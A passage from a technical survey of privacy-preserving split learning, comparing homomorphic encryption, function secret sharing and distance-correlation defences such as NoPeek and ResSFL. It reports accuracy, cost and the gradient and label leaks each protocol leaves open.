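| MIT-BIH, original network with two fully connected layers | 512 | 98.9% | Not tested |
| MIT-BIH, one fully connected layer | 512 | 92.84% | 84.69% |
| MIT-BIH, one fully connected layer | 256 | 88.06% | 85.41% |
| PTB-XL, one fully connected layer | 2,000 | 67.68% | 65.42% |

The encrypted model is 13.5 points less accurate than the original network, and 10.8 of those points were lost before encryption was applied. *Split Ways* removed a fully connected layer to keep the encrypted computation manageable, so this loss is also a consequence of encryption. Shorter training may account for part of it, because *Split Ways* trained for ten epochs, while Abuadbba and colleagues trained for 400.

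In *A More Secure Split*, encryption lowered accuracy by 8.15 points with 512 activations, about three times the 2.65% given in the abstract, and left this wider network slightly worse than the narrow one. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also give 2.65% in the abstract of *Love or Hate?*, although they tested only PTB-XL, a set of 21,837 ten-second, twelve-lead ECGs, and lost 2.26 points there.

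The evidence suggests that the approximate arithmetic did not cause the remaining loss of accuracy. The scale at Δ = 2⁴⁰ is about 500,000 times finer than at 2²¹, yet accuracy was almost the same, 85.31% against 85.41%. With 512 activations, the finest scale gave only 81.40%, more than 11 points below the unencrypted network, and rounding errors that small are very unlikely to cause so large a drop.

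A more likely cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. *Split Without a Leak* (Nguyen, Khan and Michalas, 2023) repeated the unencrypted training and got the same 88.06%, with both parties using Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. In the encrypted runs, the server used plain gradient descent, which often learns more slowly. An unencrypted run with plain gradient descent on the server would separate the two causes, but none of these papers reports one.

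Chance may also explain some of the differences in accuracy. Batch encryption changes only how the numbers are packed, yet when it was used with 256 activations, accuracy fell from 85.41% to 79.00% at one setting and rose from 80.63% to 84.36% at another. A difference of two or three points between single runs is therefore weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

The arithmetic does seem to have failed at the smallest setting, with N = 2,048 and Δ = 2¹⁶. Accuracy there was 22.65%, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. On PTB-XL, the same setting with batch encryption reached 65.33%, almost the best result, and took 2.1 hours per epoch instead of 20. Khan and colleagues suggest the network was too small and inaccurate for the errors to matter.

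*A More Secure Split* contrasts its accuracy with what Abuadbba and colleagues got using their strongest noise. But with their weakest noise, the original network still scored roughly 90%, more than any of the encrypted models. That noise gives little privacy, but the comparison shows how much less accurate the smaller network is.

### The leak in the backward pass

Encrypting the activations does not help if the server can calculate them from something else. In a linear layer, the gradient for each weight is the activation that the weight multiplies, times the gradient of the score it contributes to. Suppose the batch contains one heartbeat, the gradient of the first score is 0.2, and the first two weights for that score have gradients 0.10 and 0.06. Dividing these by 0.2 gives the activations 0.5 and 0.3. The server receives both sets of gradients unencrypted in step 4, so it can recover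 all 256 activations this way.

With several heartbeats in a batch, the weight gradients are sums. Let A be the matrix of activations and G the matrix of score gradients, each with one row per heartbeat. The client sends G and

∂J/∂W = AᵀG,

and the server solves for A. Nguyen and colleagues had the server choose a batch size of five, which makes G a square matrix with five rows and five columns, and then multiplied by its inverse. The reconstructed activations looked much like the real ones, and parts of them resembled the original heartbeats.

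The softmax makes the five entries in each row of G add up to zero, so a square G has no exact inverse. But with a batch of four heartbeats, as in *Split Ways*, the equation normally has exactly one solution. A semi-honest server could therefore recover the activations from ordinary training, without choosing the batch size or changing anything else.

*Split Ways* acknowledges the leak in a note on the backward pass. The client sends ∂J/∂W so that the server can keep its weights unencrypted and the required depth stays small. The abstract nevertheless says that the privacy of the raw data is preserved. *A More Secure Split* adds a security proof, but only against an outsider who intercepts or alters messages and does not collude with either party. The proof does not limit what the server learns, and the client still sends the server both gradients.

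The server can also learn the labels, which the U-shaped arrangement was supposed to keep from it. As in the advertising example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, ∂J/∂s, is p − y, now with one entry for each type of heartbeat. Only the entry for the correct type is negative, so the server can read the label of every training heartbeat from this gradient.

### The repair in Split Without a Leak

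Nguyen and colleagues changed the protocol so that the client sends only ∂J/∂s. The server computes ∂J/∂W itself from the encrypted activations, so the gradient and the updated weights are also encrypted. Repeated updates would exhaust the available multiplicative depth, so after each one the server adds a fixed mask to the encrypted weights and sends them to the client. The client decrypts the masked weights and sends them back, and the server removes the mask.

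As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, this last exchange appears to reopen the leak. The client returns the weights unencrypted, so the server has W before and after the update. With plain gradient descent, the difference is the learning rate times ∂J/∂W, the gradient that the new protocol was meant to hide. The server also has ∂J/∂s, so it can solve for the activations as before. The updates are small because the learning rate is 0.001, and rounding errors in the decrypted weights may obscure them. But Nguyen and colleagues do not test this, and rounding errors are not a reliable protection. The client could close the gap by encrypting the weights again before returning them. The labels would still be exposed, because the client sends ∂J/∂s unencrypted.

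The new protocol packs the data more efficiently but is less accurate:

| | No encryption | *Split Ways* | *Split Without a Leak* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH accuracy | 88.06% | 85.31% | 83.49% |
| MIT-BIH time per epoch | 8.56 seconds | 14.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| MIT-BIH data per epoch | 33 MB | 37.84 TB | 240 GB |
| PTB-XL accuracy | 67.68% | 65.42% | 58.71% |
| PTB-XL time per epoch | 15.55 seconds | 20.1 hours | 27.8 hours |
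| PTB-XL data per epoch | 317 MB | 115.64 TB | 2.6 TB |

Nguyen and colleagues report that training on MIT-BIH is about six times as fast as with the slowest setting of the older protocol, and uses almost 160 times less traffic. Training is only 1.8 times as fast, with 19 times less traffic, when compared with the older protocol's faster and slightly more accurate setting.

Larger batches save more time. With 64 heartbeats per batch, an epoch on MIT-BIH took 16 minutes, but accuracy fell to 62.08%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that build up in the encrypted arithmetic. However, they kept the learning rate and the number of epochs the same, so the model also received only a sixteenth as many updates and might have done badly even without encryption.

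### CURE: encrypting the server's part of the model

*CURE* (2024) encrypts the server's part of the model, and optionally the data. The server never sees its own weights unencrypted, so it cannot compare them before and after an update, which removes the weakness that remained in the repair. Anything the server computes with encrypted weights is also encrypted. However, encrypting the weights does not hide activations that arrive unencrypted, so a client worried about reconstruction needs the option that encrypts the data as well. *TL++* (2026), which proposes a competing system, describes CURE as protecting both activations and labels from a semi-honest server while the client computes without encryption.

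CURE also lets the server run more than one linear layer. It includes ways of packing data for fully connected and convolutional networks. As an example of the large architectures CURE can handle, the paper gives ResNet blocks, the groups of convolutional layers that make up networks such as ResNet-18.

How deep the server's part of the network can be depends on how much time the parties can spare. Each additional layer typically needs one multiplication for its weights and at least one more for a polynomial activation. Five such layers would use about ten levels of multiplicative depth in the forward pass, and the backward pass needs more. The parties can support this depth by using a larger N or by refreshing the ciphertexts along the way, but both take time. Giving the client more layers reduces the encrypted work but leaves the client with more to compute. *CURE* includes an estimator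 that recommends where to cut the network.

CURE's reported accuracy is similar to that of unencrypted split learning, and the system runs up to 210 times as fast as earlier privacy-preserving alternatives. That figure is a best case and compares CURE only with other protected systems, so users cannot tell from it how much slower CURE is than ordinary training. *TL++* describes the overhead as still substantial for deep networks that need many training steps, and adds that users may have to give up accuracy to reduce it.

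CURE has a single client, like the systems before it. If several hospitals used one shared key, each could decrypt the others' activations. Separate keys avoid this but require a multi-key encryption scheme, which *A More Secure Split* leaves to future work.

### Encrypted inference

Researchers have encrypted much larger networks for inference than for training, because inference is easier. The client sends no gradients, so the leaks in the backward pass cannot occur, and the server's weights do not change.

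An early example is Split HE, which Pereteanu and colleagues proposed in 2022 to protect the model as well as the data. The server keeps the first and last parts of the network secret and gives the client the larger middle part. The server runs the first part on the encrypted input. The client decrypts the result, runs the middle layers, encrypts the output and sends it back for the last part. This requires far less computation on encrypted data than running the whole network under encryption, and the client can use ordinary activation functions in the middle layers. *PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that each prediction still takes several seconds and needs more than one exchange of messages.

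The system that Li and colleagues published in August 2026 runs most of a VGG-16 image classifier under encryption. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, runs the first four convolutional layers and encrypts the result. A nearby "edge" server runs the next layer, and a larger cloud server runs the rest. Neither server has the secret key, so they learn nothing more by pooling what they receive. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes:

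| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | PathMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16, unencrypted | 93.40% | 94.62% |
| Version with polynomial activations, unencrypted | 88.53% | 91.44% |
| The same version, encrypted | 88.53% | 91.43% |

This comparison separates the accuracy lost by changing the network from the accuracy lost by encrypting it, which the heartbeat experiments mixed together. Changing the network lowered accuracy by 4.87 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on PathMNIST, while encrypting it lowered accuracy by at most 0.01 points. The new network also uses average pooling instead of max pooling, so the polynomial may not account for the whole drop.

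The result helps explain why the two 2025 surveys disagree about accuracy. Shabbir and colleagues write that encrypted methods maintain accuracy, which is true of the arithmetic, at least for inference with a fine enough scale. Khan and Michalas rate the loss as high, which is closer to what a user would experience, because the user also loses the accuracy that a more suitable network would have had.

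Each image took 1,033 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and required 276 megabytes of traffic. Li and colleagues estimate that running the entire network under encryption in the cloud would take almost 13 times as long. But the Raspberry Pi needed only 0.66 seconds for its layers, which make up about 30% of the network's arithmetic. At that speed it could run the whole network unencrypted in a little over two seconds, whereas encrypting the activations alone takes 17 seconds. Splitting the network makes sense here only if the model's owner will not give the device a complete copy. Li and colleagues assume the owner refuses this and lets the device hold at most 0.3% of the parameters.

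They also do not explain how the servers refresh the ciphertexts. Their settings allow a multiplicative depth of seven, but the encrypted part of the network squares its activations eleven times, and the linear layers need multiplications too.

Other implementations are much faster. *PRICE* cites a system called NeuJeans that ran a complete encrypted ResNet-18 in 14 seconds and the deeper ResNet-50 in 56 seconds.

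PRICE, from October 2026, takes 57 to 185 milliseconds per image because it encrypts only the last linear layer. A phone sends its picture to a trusted edge server, such as a gateway inside a hospital. That server runs all the earlier layers unencrypted, then encrypts the resulting 512 or 768 numbers. The cloud computes the class scores, and the edge server decrypts them. On five datasets with 9 to 1,000 classes, accuracy was the same as without encryption, and no class score changed by more than about 0.03%. The network needs no polynomial activations because the cloud computes only a linear layer.

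PRICE achieves this speed by trusting the edge server, which avoids most of the problem. That server sees the raw picture and holds the secret key, so the encryption protects users only from the cloud. The cloud also does very little of the computation. With 1,000 classes, its layer needs about 768,000 multiplications, which the edge server could do unencrypted in well under a millisecond. The cloud takes 74 milliseconds, and the network adds 19. In most of the experiments, the edge server had trained the complete model, so it already had the layer it handed to the cloud. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues argue that a shared edge server can keep keys and models in one place for many users, which is a reason to have a trusted edge server but doesn't explain why the cloud should run the last layer.

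## Function secret sharing between two servers: Split Happens

Homomorphic encryption is slow because a single server has to compute on data it cannot read. If the client can use two servers that don't share what they receive, it can split every number between them, and most of the work becomes ordinary arithmetic. *Make Split, not Hijack* applied this idea to vanilla split learning in 2024. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) extended it to the U-shaped arrangement, so that the client also keeps its labels. The extended protocol lost as little as 2 points of accuracy on handwritten digits, but about 20 on colour photographs.

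### Splitting numbers

Suppose a client uses additive secret sharing to hide the number 7. It picks 12 at random, sends it to server A, and sends −5 to server B. To hide 3, it sends −8 to A and 11 to B. Server A adds its two shares and gets 4, and server B does the same and gets 6. These results sum to 10, which is 7 + 3, but neither server has seen 7, 3 or 10.

The random number must come from the whole range of possible values. If the client picked only numbers between −20 and 20, a share of 25 on server B would show that the secret was at least 5. Real systems use whole numbers modulo 2³², which wrap around at the end of the range like the hours on a clock, so every share is equally likely, whatever the secret.

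Multiplying two secrets x and y takes more work. The usual method is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. A dealer, who prepares random material in advance, picks random numbers a and b, computes c = ab and gives each server a share of all three. The servers then reveal δ = x − a and ε = y − b to each other. These look random because a and b are random. The product is

xy = δb + εa + δε + c,

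and each server can compute its own share of the right-hand side, with only one of them adding δε. For x = 7, y = 3, a = 5 and b = 10, the servers learn δ = 2 and ε = −7, and the sum is 20 − 35 − 14 + 50 = 21. The same formula works for matrices, so it covers fully connected and convolutional layers.

### Splitting a function

ReLU depends on whether a number is positive, which a server cannot tell from its share. Function secret sharing, which Elette Boyle, Niv Gilboa and Yuval Ishai introduced in 2015, solves this by making the input public and the function secret. A dealer turns a function f into two keys, f₀ and f₁, such that f₀(x) + f₁(x) = f(x) for every x, while neither key alone reveals f. Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues (2020), in *AriaNN*, used this to train whole neural networks, and both split learning protocols build on their code. To test whether a secret y is at most zero:

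1. The dealer picks a random mask α and makes keys for the function that gives 1 if x ≤ α and 0 otherwise. Each server gets one key and one share of α.
2. Each server adds its share of α to its share of y and publishes the result, so both learn x = y + α.
3. Each server evaluates its key at x. The two outputs add up to 1 if y + α ≤ α, which means y ≤ 0, and to 0 otherwise.

With y = 7 and α = 100, both servers see 107. Their outputs might be 41 and −41. Neither server sees the sum of these outputs, which is 0 and indicates that y is positive.

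To evaluate a key, a server reads the 32 bits of x one at a time. It starts from a random seed, and at each bit it expands its current state with a pseudorandom generator and applies a correction from the key. As long as the bits of x match those of α, the two servers have different states. At the first mismatch, the corrections make the states identical, so the servers' results from later bits cancel out. If x has a 0 there and α has a 1, x is the smaller number, and the servers obtain two random-looking values that add up to 1. The values also add up to 1 if all 32 bits match.

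ReLU is then y multiplied by the result of the comparison, and this multiplication takes one Beaver triple. Unlike homomorphic encryption, this method does not need to replace ReLU with a polynomial. The comparison fails only if y + α wraps around, which happens with probability |y|/2³². Ryffel and colleagues put the failure rate at about one comparison in four million for a small digit classifier.

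### One training step

Khan and colleagues tested two networks, each with two convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected ones. The client runs the convolutional layers locally and without protection. A training step then continues as follows.

1. The client adds a random mask to its smashed data z and sends z + α to both servers.
2. The servers run the fully connected layers with Beaver triples and the ReLUs with function keys, exchanging only masked values.
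3. Each server sends the client its share of the output, and the client adds the two.
4. The client finishes the prediction, compares it with the labels and returns the loss and its gradients to the servers as shares.
5. Each server works backwards through its layers and updates its share of the weights.
6. Each server sends the client its share of ∂L/∂z. The client adds the shares and updates its convolutional layers.

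Neither server has the labels, the predictions or a readable copy of the weights. In the vanilla protocol, the client gives the servers the labels, and the servers combine their shares to read the predictions.

### Accuracy, time and traffic

The table compares the protected U-shaped model with the same model without protection, over ten epochs on a desktop computer:

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, protected | Minutes, unprotected | Minutes, protected | Traffic, unprotected | Traffic, protected |
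|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | MNIST | 99.30% | 97.21% | 1.4 | 171 | 692 MB | 1,434 MB |
| Smaller | Fashion-MNIST | 89.65% | 79.23% | 1.5 | 362 | 694 MB | 2,660 MB |
| Smaller | CIFAR | 65.79% | 45.78% | 1.2 | 570 | 578 MB | 2,217 MB |
| Larger | MNIST | 99.15% | 91.98% | 1.2 | 514 | 1,039 MB | 4,041 MB |
| Larger | Fashion-MNIST | 89.58% | 84.22% | 1.2 | 750 | 1,039 MB | 4,041 MB |
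| Larger | CIFAR | 63.70% | 44.07% | 1.0 | 996 | 866 MB | 3,367 MB |

Training took between about 120 and 1,040 times as long. It was still three to seven times faster than training with the whole network protected by AriaNN, because the client runs the convolutional layers unprotected. But the same computer trained the entire network without protection in under two minutes, so a client with similar hardware gains nothing by offloading the work.

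The best result, on MNIST with the smaller network, needs some caution. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have the same number of images of the same size, so the traffic should be the same, but it was about half as much on MNIST. Some setting probably differed between the runs.

The reported traffic also excludes the function keys. *Make Split, not Hijack* lists these at 0.12 MB per batch of 128 images, and AriaNN's at 10.6 MB. Both figures look more like amounts for a single image. The key for one 32-bit comparison takes 808 bytes by Ryffel and colleagues' formula, and their small convolutional network for digits needs about 10,000 comparisons per image. That makes 8 MB per image, or about 1 GB per batch. If the 0.12 MB is for one image, ten epochs on MNIST require about 72 GB of keys, roughly 50 times the reported traffic.

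Khan and colleagues describe their protocol as more efficient than homomorphic encryption, but they did not run an encrypted model for comparison. As a rough comparison, the encrypted protocol in *Split Without a Leak* took 0.63 seconds per heartbeat, while the smaller network here took 0.017 seconds per digit, about 36 times less. Much of the difference may come from batch size. With 64 heartbeats per batch instead of a handful, the encrypted protocol took only 0.07 seconds per heartbeat, though its accuracy was poor. Secret sharing has a clearer advantage in traffic, since even with 0.12 MB of keys per image it uses about 150 times less than the encrypted protocol's 18 MB per heartbeat. It also lets the servers run several layers with ordinary ReLUs, whereas the server in the encrypted heartbeat protocols ran only one linear layer.

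Khan and Michalas, two of the three people who developed both protocols, were less optimistic in their 2025 survey, where they write that split learning with function secret sharing "remains far from practical implementation".

### Does rounding explain the lost accuracy?

As in CKKS, the software converts decimals to whole numbers, here by multiplying them by a factor such as 1,000 and dropping any digits left after the decimal point. For example, 0.1234 becomes 123 and a gradient of 0.0009 becomes 0. After each multiplication, the software rescales each share separately, which adds another small error.

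Ryffel and colleagues measured the effect of rounding by training three digit classifiers in ordinary arithmetic, in fixed-point arithmetic without secret sharing, and with full protection:

| Network | Ordinary | Fixed-point only | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | 98.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Small convolutional network | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| LeNet | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

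Rounding alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The small convolutional network lost another 0.7 points under protection, and its accuracy began to fall after about three epochs. "Split Happens" attributes this to failed comparisons, although LeNet did not have the same problem.

These errors could explain some of the loss on MNIST, but not the 20 points lost on CIFAR. When Khan and colleagues protected all of the smaller network with AriaNN, it reached 65.57% on CIFAR, half a point below the unprotected model. Their protocol uses the same arithmetic on fewer layers, so it should lose less. The vanilla protocol also fell to about 45%, so the way the split was implemented probably caused the loss.

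The client's convolutional layers may not have been trained in the protected runs. Training them requires the gradient ∂L/∂z, which has as many entries as the smashed data, so the servers should send the client at least as much as they receive from it. In the protected MNIST run, the client sent 1,334 MB and the servers sent 99 MB. The measurements may omit these gradients, but if the gradients never reached the client, its convolutional layers would have kept their random starting values. Random filters can be good enough for digits but are much worse for photographs, which would fit the results. The unprotected split model shows the same gap in traffic and still reached 65.79%, so the gap does not prove that the layers were untrained. One test would be to train the unprotected model without updating the client's layers. If accuracy also fell to about 45%, secret sharing would have little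 to do with the drop in accuracy.

### Does the protocol stop hijacking?

A hijacking server has to read the client's smashed data, both to train its discriminator and to decode the images at the end. It also has to send gradients of its own choosing to the client. The mask in step 1 prevents a single server from reading the data, because if α is uniformly random, z + α has the same distribution for every image. The mask also stops passive attacks such as FORA and SDAR.

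The proof in *Make Split, not Hijack* takes a different and weaker route. It assumes a semi-honest server, although hijacking by definition departs from the protocol. Its argument is that a server cannot tell which function its key represents, but the servers already know the network's architecture, and the secret hidden from them is the mask. The proofs by Khan and colleagues require only a "sufficiently large" mask, which is not enough to hide a number completely. They also use the same symbol, α, for the masks on the activations and the gradients. If a client reused the mask, a server could subtract one masked value from the other and recover almost the exact activation, since gradients are usually tiny. Drawing a fresh, uniform mask each time would avoid both problems. Neither study reports running a hijacking or reconstruction attack on the protected model.

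A dishonest server can still send false gradients. The client sums the two servers' shares, so if one server adds e to its share, the client's gradient changes by e. Because the server cannot see the smashed data, it cannot steer the client as precisely as hijacking requires, but it can ruin the training.

Multiplication creates a more serious risk. If a server misreports its share so that both servers use ε + e in place of ε, the Beaver formula gives xy + ex. With x = 7 and y = 3, setting e = 100 turns 21 into 721, and anyone who sees the result and knows e can work out that x is 7. In the vanilla protocol, the servers see the final predictions, so a dishonest server might learn about the activations this way, although the layers in between would make it harder. The U-shaped protocol is safer because only the client sees the outputs. Neither split learning protocol includes message authentication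 codes, which act as secret checksums on the shares. Ryffel and colleagues note that these codes would let the parties detect such changes and stop.

If the two servers collude, the protection disappears. Each has a share of α, so together they can reconstruct α, subtract it from z + α and recover the exact smashed data. They can then run any of the earlier attacks, including hijacking. Khan and colleagues assume that independent organisations host the servers, but the client cannot verify that these organisations keep their data apart. If both servers store their messages, they can combine them years after training, as can an intruder who breaks into both.

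Whoever generates the keys also knows α. Ryffel and colleagues rely on a trusted third party that colludes with neither server. Khan and colleagues have the keys generated on the server side without naming a dealer, but a server that generated both keys could remove every mask. The client could generate the keys instead, but it would have to create and send new ones for every comparison. *Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this reliance on a trusted dealer.

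### TL++: additive sharing without function keys

*TL++*, from June 2026, also uses two servers that must not collude, but it doesn't use function keys. It is meant for many clients, and each batch mixes records from all of them so that the gradient matches what one machine would compute on the pooled data. One server, the orchestrator, receives the labels and one share of each activation, and a helper server receives the other share.

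Each server runs its layers on its own share, which gives the right answer only if those layers are linear. The shares 1 and −2 add up to −1, for which ReLU gives 0. If each server applies ReLU to its own share, the results are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The exact version of TL++ therefore cuts the network just before its last linear layer, which turns 512 activations into ten class scores. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with traffic calculated for ten clients and a batch of 128 images:

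| Setting | Accuracy | Traffic per batch |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with all the data | 92.03% | – |
| Early cut, unprotected | 91.41% | 20.9 MB |
| Early cut, shared (approximate) | 90.36% | 64.2 MB |
| Cut before last layer, unprotected | 89.67% | 273 MB |
| Cut before last layer, shared (exact) | 90.93% | 560 MB |

The exact version comes within 1.1 points of ordinary training, but its clients run almost the whole network. They also have to synchronise their copies after every batch, which accounts for nearly all the traffic. Estimated network time is about 3 seconds per batch, compared with 0.17 seconds for the unprotected early cut.

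In theory, exact sharing gives the same results as the unprotected model with the same cut. Here it scored 1.3 points higher than that model, and the standard deviations over five runs were 0.17 and 0.27, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The equations in *TL++* suggest another explanation. Both servers have the weights W of the last layer and the gradient H of the loss with respect to the scores. The gradient at the cut is HWᵀ. According to the equations, each server computes this full gradient and sends it to the client as its "share", and the client adds the two and gets twice the correct gradient. If the code follows the equations, the clients' layers may have trained with double the intended step size, which could explain the difference. Each server would also have the full gradient that the sharing was supposed to hide.

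The approximate version applies ReLU to each share separately. With masks as large as security requires, this would add equally large noise to the activations, and no classifier could reach 90%. The masks in those runs were therefore probably too small to hide much.

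## Penalising dependence between input and activations: NoPeek

Instead of adding noise to its smashed data or encrypting it, a client can train its layers to pass on less of the input in the first place. Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, do this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

α₁ · DCOR(X, Z) + α₂ · L(ŷ, y).

Here X is a batch of inputs, Z is the smashed data and L is the usual classification loss. DCOR is the distance correlation, which Abuadbba and colleagues used to measure how much the activations in their heartbeat model leaked. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between privacy and accuracy.

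The penalty depends only on the client's data and layers, so the client can compute the penalty's gradient locally and add it to the one the server returns, with no changes to the server. After training, the client drops the penalty and sends its activations without noise, so predictions need no extra work. However, the client must retrain its layers, so the method cannot be used with the closed commercial models that Okada and Nishio study.

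### Distance correlation on four records

For a batch of n records, the client computes the distance correlation in three steps.

1. It fills one n × n matrix with the distances between every pair of inputs, aᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, and another with the distances between the corresponding activations, bᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖.
2. It centres each matrix by subtracting from every entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding the mean of the whole matrix. This gives A and B.
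3. It computes DCOR = √( Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²) ).

Suppose four records have the inputs 0, 0, 1 and 1. Every distance is 0 or 1 and every mean is 0.5, so centring turns each 0 into −0.5 and each 1 into 0.5. If the activations are 5, 5, 9 and 9, B has the same pattern, with −2 and 2 in place of −0.5 and 0.5. The products of matching entries add up to 16, the denominator is √(4 × 64) = 16, and DCOR is 1. If the activations are 5, 9, 5 and 9, half the products are 1 and half are −1, so DCOR is 0 and the activations carry no information about the inputs.

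A client without noise could not produce the second case, because equal inputs always give equal activations. Over all possible inputs, the distance correlation between its inputs and activations can reach 0 only if it sends the same activations every time. NoPeek can therefore reduce the dependence but not remove it.

### The original experiments

Vepakomma and colleagues assumed the attacker had some raw records and their activations. They trained ResNet-18 with and without the penalty, which they applied to a layer in the middle of the network. For CIFAR-10, they then trained a decoder on 90% of the 10,000 validation images and tested it on the rest. The decoder produced nothing meaningful from the NoPeek activations, but its reconstructions from the unprotected network were also imperfect.

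On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the network predicted age, race and gender. Most reconstructed faces were unidentifiable and looked like an average face. Accuracy was 0.82 with NoPeek, while uniform noise on the activations reduced it to chance. The choice of noise level favours NoPeek, because less noise would have kept accuracy above chance. Reconstructions of retinal photographs lost fine blood vessels even without the penalty and lost more with it.

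The penalty lowered the distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22. Vepakomma and colleagues report that accuracy fell much less, but they show the drop only in plots. They do not recommend a fixed weight for the penalty, since the best weight depends on the position and type of the protected layer.

The penalty takes time to work, so activations sent early in training would be exposed. NoPeek therefore includes a burn-in period in which the client trains alone to reduce the activations' correlation with the inputs while preserving their correlation with the labels. The client sends nothing to the server until this period ends.

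### Why a low correlation does not protect a record

Distance correlation (DCOR) measures whether records that are far apart as inputs are also far apart as activations, not whether a decoder can reverse the client's layers. If the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the activations 2, 4, 1 and 3, DCOR is 0.62, but each activation still identifies one input exactly. DCOR can be much lower with more values. If a client used a fixed random table to replace each of 256 shades of grey with another, DCOR between the old and new shades would be about 0.1, but a server that learned the table could still restore every pixel.

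The correlation is averaged over a batch, so it can also be low when one patient is poorly protected. For example, a network could send the same activations for 999 patients and distinctive ones for the thousandth, which would let the server recognise that patient every time.

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a neural network can learn to exploit this weakness. They trained an encoder and a decoder on celebrity faces to minimise the distance correlation plus 50 times the reconstruction error. After 10,000 steps, the correlation was as low as in a network trained only to reduce it, yet the decoder could still reconstruct the faces.

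### NoPeek against a malicious server

Vepakomma and colleagues exclude servers that interfere with training from the cases NoPeek is designed to handle. Pasquini and colleagues tested it against such a server, which sent false gradients to hijack the client's layers while the client applied the penalty. On MNIST, a penalty weight of 100 did not affect the attack. The defence worked only at very high weights, up to 10,000, where the penalty overwhelms the task loss and even an honest server could not train a useful model.

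The server can also defeat these high weights by enlarging its gradients. When it multiplied its loss by 25, even the highest weights failed. A weight of 10,000 against a loss 25 times as large has the same relative strength as 400 against the original loss. The client could clip the server's gradients, but this would also slow honest training. The server could also steer the client towards an encoding with low distance correlation, like the one for celebrity faces, so that the penalty no longer opposed the attack.

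### NoPeek against passive attacks

Later tests on semi-honest servers weight the penalty by α and the task loss by 1 − α. The table shows the results for the SDAR attack by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-100 and for the FORA attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* on CIFAR-10:

| α | SDAR: error (MSE) | SDAR: training accuracy | FORA: SSIM | FORA: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 96.32% | 0.830 | 71.25% |
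| 0.2 | 0.031 | 94.83% | 0.692 | 70.91% |
| 0.4 | 0.041 | 94.31% | – | – |
| 0.5 | – | – | 0.628 | 70.06% |
| 0.8 | 0.043 | 74.57% | 0.563 | 69.72% |

Zhu and colleagues gave the server's simulator the same penalty so that it would imitate the protected client. They conclude that the defence is not viable, because at α = 0.8 the pictures were still recognisable and accuracy had fallen by 22 points. The result is more favourable at α = 0.4, where the attack's error was nearly twice as high as without protection and accuracy fell by 2 points.

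FORA recovered the structure of the pictures but often got the colours wrong. At α = 0.5, NoPeek protected about as well as differentially private training at ε = 10, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 9.3 for private training. On a simpler task, detecting smiles in celebrity photographs, the SSIM fell from 0.476 to 0.266 at α = 0.8 with no loss of accuracy.

NoPeek's measured protection depends heavily on the strength of the decoder used to attack it. In *ResSFL*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2022) attacked NoPeek on CIFAR-100 with decoders of increasing size. At the highest penalty weight they used, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.1%, and the reconstruction error was 0.051 with the smallest decoder but only 0.019 with the best one. A test with a simple decoder, like the original test, can therefore make NoPeek look much safer than it is.

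It is less clear whether NoPeek works better than noise. Li and colleagues found that Laplace noise reduced accuracy about as much as NoPeek did, to 62.2%, but raised the best decoder's error to only 0.008. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, noise did better, with an SSIM of 0.394 at 70.62% accuracy. Much of the difference is probably because Li and colleagues added noise to a model that was already trained, while the model in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* was trained with it.

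### The client's extra work and the batch size

Vepakomma and colleagues' code compares every record in a batch with every other, so the work per record grows in proportion to the batch size. The client in the ResSFL experiments turns 3,072 input values into 8,192 activations, which takes about 21.5 million multiplications per picture. With a batch of 128, computing the distances adds roughly 128 × (3,072 + 8,192), or 1.4 million, multiplications per picture. With a batch of 1,024, it adds 11.5 million, more than half as many as the layers need. The backward pass adds more in both cases.

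*InfoDecom* (2025), which proposes another defence, reports an inference time of 0.94 milliseconds per face photograph for NoPeek and 0.26 for the client's layers alone. However, the client doesn't need the penalty for inference, so the NoPeek figure probably includes the time taken to compute it.

Small batches need less computation but make the estimate less reliable. If three inputs are all equally far apart and so are their activations, the two centred matrices have the same pattern and DCOR is 1, regardless of which activation belongs to which input. Data with thousands of dimensions can come close to this equal spacing, because the distances between unrelated records tend to be similar. A small batch can therefore give a high correlation even when there is little dependence, and values from different batch sizes are not directly comparable.

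### ResSFL: training against a simulated attacker

ResSFL replaces distance correlation with a direct test of whether a decoder can recover the input. During training, the client alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a decoder to reconstruct its inputs from the smashed data, scoring the results by SSIM.
2. It holds the decoder fixed and trains its own layers to lower the classification loss plus λ times the decoder's score.

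Training against a weak decoder gives little protection against a strong attacker, but the strongest decoder in the paper needs 76.2 million operations per picture, more than three times as many as the client's layers. In ResSFL, an "expert" (a powerful client or a third party) therefore first trains the client's layers on another dataset against the strong decoder. The expert also narrows the smashed data to a few channels, called a bottleneck. The clients then fine-tune these layers slowly against a small decoder, which they update only once every five steps. The method adds about 27% to the client's computation and protects the data from the first epoch.

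When the expert had trained on CIFAR-10, these were the results:

| Clients' task | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, ResSFL | Error of best attack (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 67.5% | 0.050 |
| House numbers | 96.1% | 96.0% | 0.045 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 82.2% | 65.2% | 0.021 |
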